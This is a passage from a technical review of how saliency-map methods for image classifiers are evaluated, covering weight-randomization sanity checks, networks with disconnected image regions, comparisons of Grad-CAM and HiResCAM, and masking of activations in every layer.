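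A small example shows why guided backpropagation can change little when the output weights are replaced. Let the input be (1, 0), and let four hidden units have the input weights (1, 2), (1, −2), (2, 1) and (2, −1). All four pass through ReLU because their weights point roughly towards the input. With output weights (1, −1, −1, 2), the output is 2 and the gradient is (2, 1). Guided backpropagation drops the two units with negative output weights and gives (5, 0), which has the same direction as the input. If the output weights are replaced with (−1, 1, 1, −1), the output falls to 0 and the gradient becomes (0, −2), but guided backpropagation gives (3, −1), which is still close to the direction of the input. Guided backpropagation adds up only weight vectors that point roughly towards the input, with positive coefficients, so their components in other directions tend to cancel.

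Zheng and colleagues regard such a map as the input information the network uses, rather than a score for each pixel. In that view, insensitivity to the weights is less of a defect. But if an untrained network's map already reproduces the picture, seeing the picture in a trained network's map doesn't show what training added.

### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original tasks partly caused the failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map should highlight the digit. The map for a random network may highlight it too, so the two maps can agree even when the saliency method isn't at fault.

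They draw the experiment as a causal graph with four variables: the task T, the image X, the model M (trained or random) and the map S. The image and the model both affect the map. The task affects both of them, since it determines what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the path M ← T → X → S confounds the comparison, and they average over tasks to remove the confounding:

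Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. Strictly, that path runs through the image, so the 2018 tests blocked it by holding the image fixed. The objection is stronger as a point about which tasks the tests cover. In natural tasks, the right evidence tends to coincide with whatever stands out, and a saliency method might still respond to the network on other tasks.

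Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST image. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, each to 99% accuracy. For the same image, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second. They also paired small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and took the label from the espresso's group of classes. For a network trained on these pairs, both methods marked only the espresso. For a random network, or one not yet trained on the pairs, they marked both pictures.

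The two-network comparison relies on example maps rather than similarity scores, but it tests model-dependence better than the original test because both networks work and the correct answer is known. Its result is compatible with the theory above, which concerns random weights, because guided backpropagation can trace the whole picture in a random network and still leave parts out in a trained one. A failure is therefore evidence against a method only for the type of image and task tested. On ordinary photographs, guided backpropagation may still produce maps that look the same whatever the network has learned.

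### Noise and the layers that survive

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) considered why two tests of saliency methods gave conflicting results. When they randomized weights, guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. When they replaced high-scoring patches of the image with blurred ones, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than those three methods. They found two faults in the weight test that could explain the conflict.

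First, noisy maps score well. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance near zero, so the factor is tiny. A random number generator would thus get almost the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are themselves noisy, which gives gradient maps an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

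Second, randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers working until the last steps. If they don't respond to a patch of lake, no upper layer can respond to it, random or not, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark throughout. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a neuron, and every activation in one is at least ten times any in the other. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution under random weights. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomizing a layer may barely alter the output. In one such case, with ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomization were strongly correlated, and the LRP map stayed largely the same, as it should have.

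Binder and colleagues accept the weight test as a yes-or-no check but reject it as a way to rank the methods that pass. The occlusion results don't show that guided backpropagation is faithful, because a map that outlines the main object will do well on an occlusion test whenever the network uses that object, even if the map doesn't depend on the network. Binder and colleagues also call the occlusion test imperfect, since it relies on images outside the training distribution.

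The sign problem had already prompted an objection from Sundararajan and Taly, who found in a 2018 note cited by Binder and colleagues that integrated gradients passes the cascading test if one compares signed maps. Gradient times input can also pass with a simple addition. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) compute a map for every class and set a pixel to zero unless the chosen class gives it the most extreme score. In a random network with k classes, a pixel survives with probability of only about 1/k, so the map goes almost blank. The same happened when they randomized any single layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network for ImageNet. By eye, the trained network's maps remained comparable in quality to those from ordinary gradient times input. The method does pass the test, since its map now responds visibly to the weights. But it passes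 by blanking the random network's map, which is no evidence that the surviving pixels in the trained network's map are the right ones.

### Repaired versions of the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two fixes. The first, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), averages each map over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods. They also randomized from the bottom up, so that no trained lower layers could preserve the original pattern. The scores of gradient-based methods got worse, while those of guided backpropagation barely changed. Still, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise accounts for a small part of the gap.

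The second repair, Efficient MPRT, drops the similarity measure. It randomizes the whole network at once and computes

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

where e is the original map, ê is the map from the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. The idea is that a random network should yield a more disordered map. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient-based methods, reversing the 2018 order. No method led consistently across ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion MNIST. An entirely random map usually ranked low, but in some settings it beat Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image.

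A histogram doesn't record where the scores are, which seems a serious weakness in a test of maps. If a four-pixel map changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), q is zero even though the evidence has moved to the opposite end. A gradient map that changes from one noisy pattern to another would also have a q near zero, which may partly explain why guided backpropagation overtook it.

Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests by checking whether their scores stayed stable under minor disturbances and reacted to severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, all three versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. One of the repaired versions scored higher than the original in each of 16 settings, though often by less than the margin of error. All the saliency methods changed to some degree under randomization, so they all pass if the test only requires the weights to have some effect,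 which is a very low bar.

### A different verdict from chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, ran cascading randomization on Inception v3 networks trained to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or pneumonia. Guided backpropagation passed on both datasets, and the plain gradient failed on one. The table gives the SSIM between the maps of the trained and the fully random network for six of the eight methods, with the passing threshold in brackets. XRAI builds on integrated gradients and scores whole regions.

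| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.250 (0.239), fail | 0.173 (0.200), pass |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 (0.239), fail | 0.230 (0.212), fail |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435), pass | 0.369 (0.542), pass |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359), pass | 0.234 (0.299), pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627), pass | 0.494 (0.564), pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631), fail | 0.723 (0.646), fail |

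Much of the disagreement comes from the threshold. Arun and colleagues passed a method if randomizing the network changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray did. Each method therefore had its own threshold, and a method could fail even if its maps changed more than those of a method that passed. For pneumothorax, the gradient method failed and guided backpropagation passed, although the gradient maps changed more (0.250 against 0.355, where lower means more change). Chest X-rays also share the same anatomy, so maps for two patients may look alike, which would make the threshold easier to reach.

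The pass was also marginal. On the pneumothorax images, guided backpropagation cleared its threshold by 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.076. On both datasets, it passed only at the last step, when the bottom layer was also randomized. Arun and colleagues describe this as a limitation of the method's sensitivity to trained weights.

Another of their results supports the 2018 conclusion more directly. They measured how well each map located the pneumonia that radiologists had marked with boxes. Guided backpropagation maps from a random network did about as well as those from the trained one, with no statistically significant difference. But on the pneumothorax images, the trained network's maps did better.

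### Whether maps for single images depend only weakly on the classifier

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, claim more generally that any map computed for a single input depends only weakly on the classifier. They treat a classifier as a set of pieces, each handling a different group of similar images. A saliency method depends weakly on the classifier if it gives nearly the same map for two images that different pieces handle. For example, a panda on a chair and a queen on a throne may get matching maps if their silhouettes match, although the classifier computes very different things for them. They add that a method used to explain a known label may explain an idealized classifier that is certain of that label, instead of the actual one.

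They offer no experiment that tests this, and the definition doesn't capture the problem. A heatmap shows only where the evidence is, so if the classifier used the outline in both photographs, two faithful maps should match. A classifier could also compute 2x₁ + x₂ for one group of images and 2x₁ + x₂ + 5 for another. Its gradient is (2, 1) in both groups and comes entirely from the weights, yet under the definition the gradient depends only weakly on the classifier.

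Testing whether a saliency map depends on the classifier requires keeping the image fixed and changing the classifier. Plain gradient maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights, and the maps from both methods changed with the task when Yona and Greenfeld trained two networks on the same images. Some methods do depend only weakly on the classifier in some settings, but these results show that explaining one image at a time does not by itself cause this.

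### How researchers use the tests now

By 2025 the weight test had become routine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a standard measure of fidelity. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the original top-down procedure to a newer type of image network. Researchers have also applied the same reasoning beyond saliency maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extracted features from the activations of trained and random language models and found that automatic interpretability ratings were similar for both in many settings.

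Many researchers now treat the test as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls both tests necessary but not sufficient. *GeoXplain* (2026) takes the same position after randomizing the weather model Aurora. Maps from several methods collapsed once the randomization reached the input layers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues' objections and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic.

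The choice of similarity measure still matters as much as it did in 2018. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, randomizing the top three layers barely changed one method's maps by rank correlation (about 1.00) or HOG similarity (about 0.99), but SSIM fell to around 0.5. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map whose cosine similarity to the original stayed at 0.963 after full randomization, but its top-scoring tenth of patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Almost any two smooth maps with no negative values have high cosine similarity, so the overlap is the better guide.

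*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward calculations that produce the maps, and can distinguish trained networks from random ones even when their maps look alike. But this is evidence about the calculation, so it doesn't help someone who sees only the heatmap.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) compares a trained weather model's maps with those of five random versions of the model. It also correlates both kinds of map with the input, which the original test did not do. This directly measures whether a map copies the data.

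Some papers still draw stronger conclusions from passing the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports a score of 0.051 for a new method and concludes that its maps reflect the workings of the model rather than a shortcut such as outlining the object. The method trains a second network to produce maps from the first network's internal activations. Randomizing the first network gives the second one activations unlike any it was trained on, so its maps would probably change even if they had not been faithful.

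### Why a map that passes can still be wrong

Suppose a program generates a picture of random noise, using a network's weights as the seed. Any change to the weights produces a different picture, so the picture passes both tests even though it contains no information about the evidence in the photograph. A faithful map shifted fifty pixels to the left would also pass.

Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If a map is the same for a trained and a random network, on an image where the correct evidence is not just whatever stands out, the map does not reflect what the network learned. To show that a map is right, an experimenter has to know in advance at least part of what it should show, for instance by using a network with no connections to part of the image.

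Randomization also destroys the prediction the map was supposed to explain. A fully random network doesn't recognize herons, so there is no correct map of how it recognized one. Activation erasure leaves the trained weights intact, so an experimenter can still check the map against what the network learned.

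## Tests on networks that cannot see part of the image

An experimenter can also erase a region's activations permanently by setting to zero the weights that carry them towards the output. The region then contributes nothing to any class score, so a faithful map must leave it blank. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states this rule as an axiom called Sensitivity-(b), which gives a feature a score of zero if the function does not mathematically depend on it. Any nonzero score that a map still gives the region must come from the image or the saliency method.

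Unlike a fully random network, a network with a blind region can still classify images well. The experimenter also doesn't have to choose a replacement value, because the network multiplies whatever the region contains by zero.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau used this design to test Grad-CAM and related methods in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024; extended abstract in the IJCAI 2025 proceedings). They started from VGG16, a convolutional network that ends in three fully connected layers, in which each unit has a separate weight for every activation in the previous layer. They removed the last pooling step, which left a final convolutional layer of 14 × 14 positions. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed all the weights from the bottom nine rows of positions at zero throughout training.

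Each of the top five rows of activations, which still reach the output, depends on a wide area of the photograph, so the blind area is much smaller than nine fourteenths of the image. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the connections back and found that the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. They call this strip the dead zone.

They trained the network on ImageNet with the usual random flips and crops. It put the correct class first for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the cut. They attribute the small drop in accuracy to ImageNet photographs usually being centred on the object. Because the zeros were there from the start of training, the cut does not give the later layers off-distribution inputs.

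They then made two sets of 100 images, each showing two animals of the same class, with one of them in the dead zone. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. This leaves a visible seam, so for STACK-GEN they used the image generator DALL·E 3 to draw one animal on top of another, and cropped the pictures to fit.

Their measure μ is the square root of the sum of squared scores in the dead zone, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. The table gives the average of 100 × μ for each method. All the methods except HiResCAM compute one weight per channel and add up the weighted feature maps.

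| Method | Source of the channel weights | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average derivative | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive derivatives, rescaled with higher-order ones | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Derivatives averaged in proportion to activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Class score when the feature map masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Opti-CAM | Search for the weights that maximize that score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
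| Ablation-CAM | Drop in class score when the channel is erased | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern shared by the feature maps | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | A separate derivative at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A map that was equally bright everywhere would score about 49, so most of these methods favour the part of the image that the network can use. A value of 22.7 means that the dead zone holds about 5% of the map's squared scores. That share is small, but it should be zero, and the results varied a lot between images (by ±13.4 for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX). EigenCAM did no better than a uniform map. It uses neither the class score nor the layers where the cut was made, so the cut cannot affect its map.

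Ablation-CAM itself works by erasing activations, one channel at a time. It records how far the class score falls after each erasure, which correctly measures how much the network relied on that channel. But it erases the channel at every position at once, so the drop doesn't show which positions mattered. Ablation-CAM then applies the resulting weight to every position, including those in the dead zone.

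### Why Grad-CAM highlights the dead zone

An example with one channel and two positions shows the fault. Suppose the activation is 2 at the top and 5 at the bottom, and the next layer multiplies the top activation by 1 and the bottom one by 0. The class score is then 2, all of it from the top.

1. The derivative of the class score is 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom.
2. Grad-CAM averages the two derivatives and gets a channel weight of ½.
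3. It multiplies both activations by this weight, which gives the map (1, 2.5).

Grad-CAM gives the higher score to the position that the network does not use. If the bottom activation rises from 5 to 9, the class score stays at 2, but Grad-CAM's score for the bottom rises from 2.5 to 4.5. So where the network does not use the activations, the map depends on the data.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a general result for a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one fully connected layer. The fully connected weights for the lower half of the image are zero. All the other weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If the network has V > 20 channels, the average Grad-CAM score at any position satisfies

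E[score] ≥ (V − 20)/√V × √(h′w′/16π) × τ²/(hw) × ‖m‖

where h × w is the size of the feature maps before pooling and h′ × w′ their size afterwards. The last factor, ‖m‖, is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the patch of the image at that position. The bound is positive for every patch that isn't completely black, including patches in the half that the network cannot use.

The proof follows the same steps as the example. Each channel weight is an average of random numbers and zeros, so it varies around zero. The weighted sum of the activations at a position also varies around zero, and it varies more where the activations are stronger. Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes the negative sums, which leaves a positive average. The calculation is the same for both halves, so two patches with the same ‖m‖ have the same expected score even if only one can affect the output.

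This is an average over many random networks. In about half of them, the sum at a given position is negative and the map is blank there. The main limitation, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge, is that the theorem describes networks before training. The ImageNet experiment shows that the leak can survive training, though it shows this for only one network.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had already identified the averaging step as the problem. Their method leaves it out and multiplies each activation by its own derivative:

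M(x, y) = Σₖ fₖ(x, y) · ∂s/∂fₖ(x, y)

Here s is the class score and fₖ is the k-th feature map. In the example with two positions, this correctly gives (2, 0). HiResCAM is gradient times input applied to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels.

Cut positions always have a derivative of zero, so HiResCAM leaves them blank in any network. If the network has only one fully connected layer after the convolutions, the values of M also add up to the class score, apart from the bias. Draelos and Carin offer no such guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG16. HiResCAM's perfect result on VGG16 shows that it leaves the cut positions blank, but not that the rest of the map is right.

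HiResCAM also left too much of the image blank, emptying the bottom 61% although the dead zone covers only 24%. The rest of the blank area can affect the output because its pixels feed into the top five rows of the last convolutional layer. Like the other CAM methods, HiResCAM maps each score in that layer to the corresponding position in the image, so evidence from these pixels appears higher up than it should.

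Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM also deviates in networks without a cut. They trained variants of two standard networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, on photographs of 20 kinds of object, with a single fully connected layer at the end. They measured how far each Grad-CAM map was from the positions' true contributions to the class score. The average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero because its map consists of those contributions. These distances have no natural scale, so they show that Grad-CAM deviates but not how badly it would mislead a viewer.

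Viewers may well prefer Grad-CAM's maps, though they are less faithful than HiResCAM's. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps and, for most classes, judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. With the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1%). On chest CT scans, by contrast, Grad-CAM wrongly suggested that a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM pointed to the lungs.

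Many common networks do not have this fault. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet average each feature map over all its positions before the final layer, so every position has the same weight. Averaging the derivatives then changes nothing, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps at the last convolutional layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify limiting their theorem to one fully connected layer by noting that this has been the dominant design since ResNet. But the theorem depends on weights that differ between positions, and ResNet's averaging step makes them equal.

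### Four photographs with separate classifiers

Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), disconnected parts of the image without retraining the network. They built on the Grid Pointing Game, an earlier test that arranges photographs of different classes in a grid and runs the network on the whole grid. It measures the fraction of a map's positive score that falls in the cell of the class being explained. In a 2 × 2 grid, a map spread evenly over the image gets 0.25 and a map confined to that cell gets 1.

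However, the other cells can affect the class score. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, the network may use features of both dogs as evidence for one breed. A map that highlights both dogs would lose points even if it were faithful.

In DiFull, the version used in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), each photograph in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the classification layers, so no other photograph can affect its class scores. This is equivalent to setting the connecting weights to zero. It is stricter than covering the other photographs because, as the paper points out, a covered patch can still influence the network through its shape and location. The bottom-right photograph belongs to the same class as the top-left one, which exposes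 methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

They computed 2,000 maps per method, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. The 2022 paper covers VGG11 and ResNet-18, and the 2023 paper found similar trends in seven convolutional networks.

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM all highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. Layer-CAM, which like HiResCAM keeps a separate derivative for each position, did not. RISE, which covers the image with random masks and records the class score for each, also gave credit to the disconnected photograph, because a disconnected pixel gets credit whenever it is visible together with useful ones. Ordinary occlusion maps were almost perfect, because covering a disconnected photograph cannot change the output.

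The plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were also nearly perfect, because no derivative passes back through a zero weight. Guided backpropagation failed the 2018 randomization tests and Grad-CAM passed them, so the two kinds of test detect different faults. Guided backpropagation is sensitive to whether a connection exists, even where it hardly responds to what the network has learned. Grad-CAM does respond to the learned weights, but it discards the positions where they apply.

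LRP did well too, but Rao and colleagues showed how to make one version of it fail without changing the network's output. They inserted a layer with two extra units. One adds up all the activations from the disconnected cells, and the other computes the same sum with a minus sign. If the sum is 10, the units contribute +10 and −10 to the next layer, which cancel. But this version of LRP passes the score back only through positive contributions, so the −10 does not offset the +10, and nearly all the score lands on the disconnected cells. A good result on one network therefore does not guarantee a good result on another that computes the same function.

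### Comparing methods at the same layer

Saliency methods are hard to compare because people usually apply them at different depths. Grad-CAM typically starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the few layers between there and the output. Integrated gradients usually goes back to the pixels, which is much harder. Rao and colleagues treated the early layers as fixed preprocessing and applied every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer.

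On the ordinary grid test, the gradient-based methods did poorly at the input, where positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM did poorly at earlier layers. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from the layer rather than the method.

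Blurring the pixel-level maps closed much of the remaining gap. On VGG11, integrated gradients with a strong blur did better on the grid test than Grad-CAM at its usual layer. The two methods also tended to succeed and fail on the same images, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between their scores, up from 0.34 without the blur. Blurring gradient times input helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalization, a step that recentres the activations between layers. Blurring also slightly worsened results on DiFull, because it spreads scores across the borders between cells.

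### The objection that these networks are artificial

Networks with a blind strip or four separate classifiers are not used in practice, so a saliency method that fails on one might still work on an ordinary network. Rao and colleagues addressed this objection with a milder variant called DiPart, which keeps the separate classifiers but runs the convolutional layers over the whole grid, so neighbouring photographs can influence each other near the borders. The results were very similar to those for DiFull. This helps only a little, because the separate classifiers it keeps are the most artificial part of the design.

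The blind VGG16 is closer to normal use, since it has one classifier and reasonable accuracy. Taimeskhanov and colleagues stress that they did not design the cut to defeat any particular saliency method. In contrast, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, deliberately altered a network's weights and architecture so that Grad-CAM produced any map they wanted, with almost no change in accuracy. Their result matters if someone has a motive to hide what a network does, but it is weaker evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with.

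Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give a more general reply in *AttributionLab*. The inventors of saliency methods usually present them as suitable for a whole class of networks, so a method's failure on one network in that class refutes the claim. Passing a test on one network doesn't prove the claim, because the method might fail on another. This is a good answer to the claim that Grad-CAM is faithful for convolutional networks in general. It doesn't show how large the error is in a particular network, which depends on how unevenly the later layers weight different positions.

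Zhang and colleagues also explain why the known answer must come from how the network is built, not just from specially designed images. They trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge, and the network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A faithful map would have left the centre blank, so a test that required the map to highlight the central objects would have marked the map wrong.

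They therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of certain colours. Every pixel of a given colour contributes equally, so the correct map is known everywhere, not only in a blind region. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, highlighted the right pixels but gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. A dead zone could not have revealed this error, because it lies entirely in the part of the image that the network uses.

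### From blind networks to ordinary ones

Rao and colleagues call a good DiFull result necessary but not sufficient, because the test does not examine the scores inside the correct cell. Random noise confined to that cell would get a perfect result. DiFull checks that irrelevant features score zero, but not that relevant features get non-zero scores. Sundararajan and colleagues made both requirements axioms. Their axiom for relevant features, Sensitivity-(a), states that if changing a single feature from its baseline value changes the output, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both violate Sensitivity-(a), yet both were nearly perfect on DiFull.

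How far a failure carries over to an ordinary network depends on the architecture. Grad-CAM's fault matters for a network like VGG16, whose fully connected layers can weight the same channel differently at different positions, but not at the last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet. Grad-CAM failed on ResNets in DiFull only because the separate classifiers replaced the usual average over all positions with a local one. The fault can return if Grad-CAM is applied to an earlier layer of a ResNet, because the derivatives there differ between positions.

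Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision, are harder to test this way. In many of them, every position can use information from the whole image from the first layer, so cutting off some positions near the output would not stop any part of the image from affecting the result. Rao and colleagues left transformers to future work. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 saliency methods on eight convolutional, transformer and hybrid networks. The CAM methods had limited robustness on transformers of this kind, so results from convolutional networks are a poor guide to them.

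In an ordinary trained network, hardly any region contributes exactly zero, so no part of the map has a right answer known in advance. These tests can disqualify a saliency method, but they cannot check the particular map that a doctor or engineer is using. Checking that map requires masking a region only temporarily.

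## Erasing an image region's activations in every layer

Erasing an image region's activations in every layer is meant to make a convolutional network compute as if the region were not there, without changing the network's weights. Painting the region grey in the input photograph does not do this, because the network processes the grey patch like any other part of the picture.

### Why covering the input once is not enough

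If six pixels in a row all have the value 5, a filter that subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it outputs only zeros. Covering the last three pixels with zeros changes the row to (5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0) and the filter's output to (0, 0, 5, 0, 0). The 5 in the output marks an edge created by the cover, and later layers may respond to a set of such edges as if they outlined an object.

Later layers also mix covered and uncovered areas. With filters three positions wide, each layer spreads information one position further in both directions. After five layers, every position under a cover ten positions wide depends partly on uncovered areas, and the cover affects five positions on either side of it.

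In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how blacking out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs changed models' predictions. When a random half of the patches were black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Many predictions changed even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. They call this missingness bias, a change in output caused by how the region was removed rather than by what it showed. Other fill colours gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias, but the object often remained roughly recognizable even in a fully blurred photograph.

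### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, pass a mask through the network alongside the activations. The mask is 1 at positions to keep and 0 at positions to erase. Each convolutional or pooling layer then works in four steps:

1. Set the activations at masked positions to zero.
2. Starting at the border, fill a strip of the masked area with the average of the neighbouring unmasked values. The strip is as wide as the layer's filter.
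3. Apply the layer as usual.
4. Compute the mask for the next layer. A position stays unmasked if at least one of the inputs behind it was unmasked.

In the row of pixels, step 2 continues the 5s into the masked area, so the filter no longer detects an edge at the border. The values still drop from 5 to 0 deeper inside, but only windows that lie entirely in the masked area include this drop, and the new mask discards their output.

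Step 4 keeps the activations that straddle the border. Discarding them would shrink the visible part of the image at every layer until little was left. Keeping them shrinks the masked area instead. In a ResNet, skip connections counteract this because the skip branch still has the old mask, and the method keeps only positions that are unmasked in both branches when they meet.

Layer masking also corrects the average that the network takes over all positions near its final layer. If a feature map has the values (8, 4, 0, 0) and the last two positions are masked, the plain average is 3. Layer masking divides this by the unmasked share, ½, to get 6, the average of the visible positions.

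Balasubramanian and Feizi removed more and more patches from ImageNet photographs and plotted ResNet-50's accuracy against the share removed. The table gives the area under that curve, which is roughly the average accuracy.

| Method | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

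When removed patches were filled with black or grey, removing patches at random did more damage than removing the most salient ones first. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the pattern the removed patches form, since scattered patches, unlike a solid block, look like a maze. With layer masking, removing the most salient patches first does the most damage, as expected.

Much of the improvement comes from the padding. Averaged over several ways of dividing the image and removing its parts, the area was 0.440 for grey and 0.560 for layer masking. Filling the masked region with zeros in every layer instead of padding it gave only 0.450. Padding and masking just the first two blocks of the network gave 0.510. Repeated erasure therefore achieves little if there is still an abrupt border at each layer.

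They also tested whether a model can recognize an object from the shape of its mask, since a blacked-out region shaped like sunglasses is good evidence for "sunglasses". They masked each object along its outline, then cut the same mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to opposite corners. Of the methods compared, layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with the intact mask, as expected if it lets through less information about the object, and the highest with the broken mask. Masks could also mislead the model, with blacked-out prairie grouse often classified as black grouse.

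Layer masking is not the best choice for every network. Grey patches were no longer off-distribution for a ResNet-50 that had seen them during training, and it scored 0.723 with grey patches in random order and 0.605 with layer masking.

The masking method also changes the saliency maps that depend on it. LIME, a common example, masks random groups of image segments, records the class score each time and fits a weighted sum to the results, using the weights as the map. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest in each of 512 photographs. Accuracy fell to 0.334 when LIME had used layer masking, 0.609 when it had used grey and 0.701 when it had used black. They replaced the patches with grey in all three cases, which should have favoured the grey version, so the advantage of layer masking is fairly convincing. The layer-masking maps also matched the objects'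 outlines better, but that is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Activation-Deactivation and the ConvAD algorithm

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, propose a more general version of the idea, with an algorithm for convolutional networks called ConvAD. For each position in a layer, it looks up the positions in the previous layer that feed into it and computes the share that is unmasked:

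Φ = (unmasked inputs) / (all inputs)

The position stays active if Φ is greater than a threshold τ. Otherwise ConvAD sets its activations to zero in every channel.

For the mask (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and a filter three positions wide, the four complete windows have shares of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, from left to right. With τ = 0, only the last is erased, so the masked area shrinks by one position. With τ = 0.5, the last two are erased and the border stays where it was. With τ = 0.7, only the first is kept, so the masked area grows by one position.

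ConvAD doesn't have to erase activations after every operation, because ReLU and normalization act on each position separately and so cannot spread a masked region's influence. Instead, it multiplies the activations by the mask at checkpoints. It places these just before each further convolution, and both before and after any operation that changes the size of the feature maps, such as pooling.

Chanchal and colleagues prove that the modified network N′ gives the same output as the original network N if nothing is masked:

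N′(x, 1) = N(x) for every input x

When nothing is masked, every share is 1, so every checkpoint multiplies the activations by 1. At the edge of the image, this requires counting the network's own padding as unmasked or keeping τ low. In a corner, only four of the nine inputs to a 3 × 3 filter are real, so a threshold of 0.5 would otherwise erase the activation there. The theorem guarantees a fair starting point for a before-and-after comparison, but it does not cover the network's behaviour once something is masked.

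According to Chanchal and colleagues, layer masking can change the output even with an empty mask. But Balasubramanian and Feizi's published formulas reduce to the original network in that case, so the discrepancy probably comes from the implementation.

### Which pixels are enough

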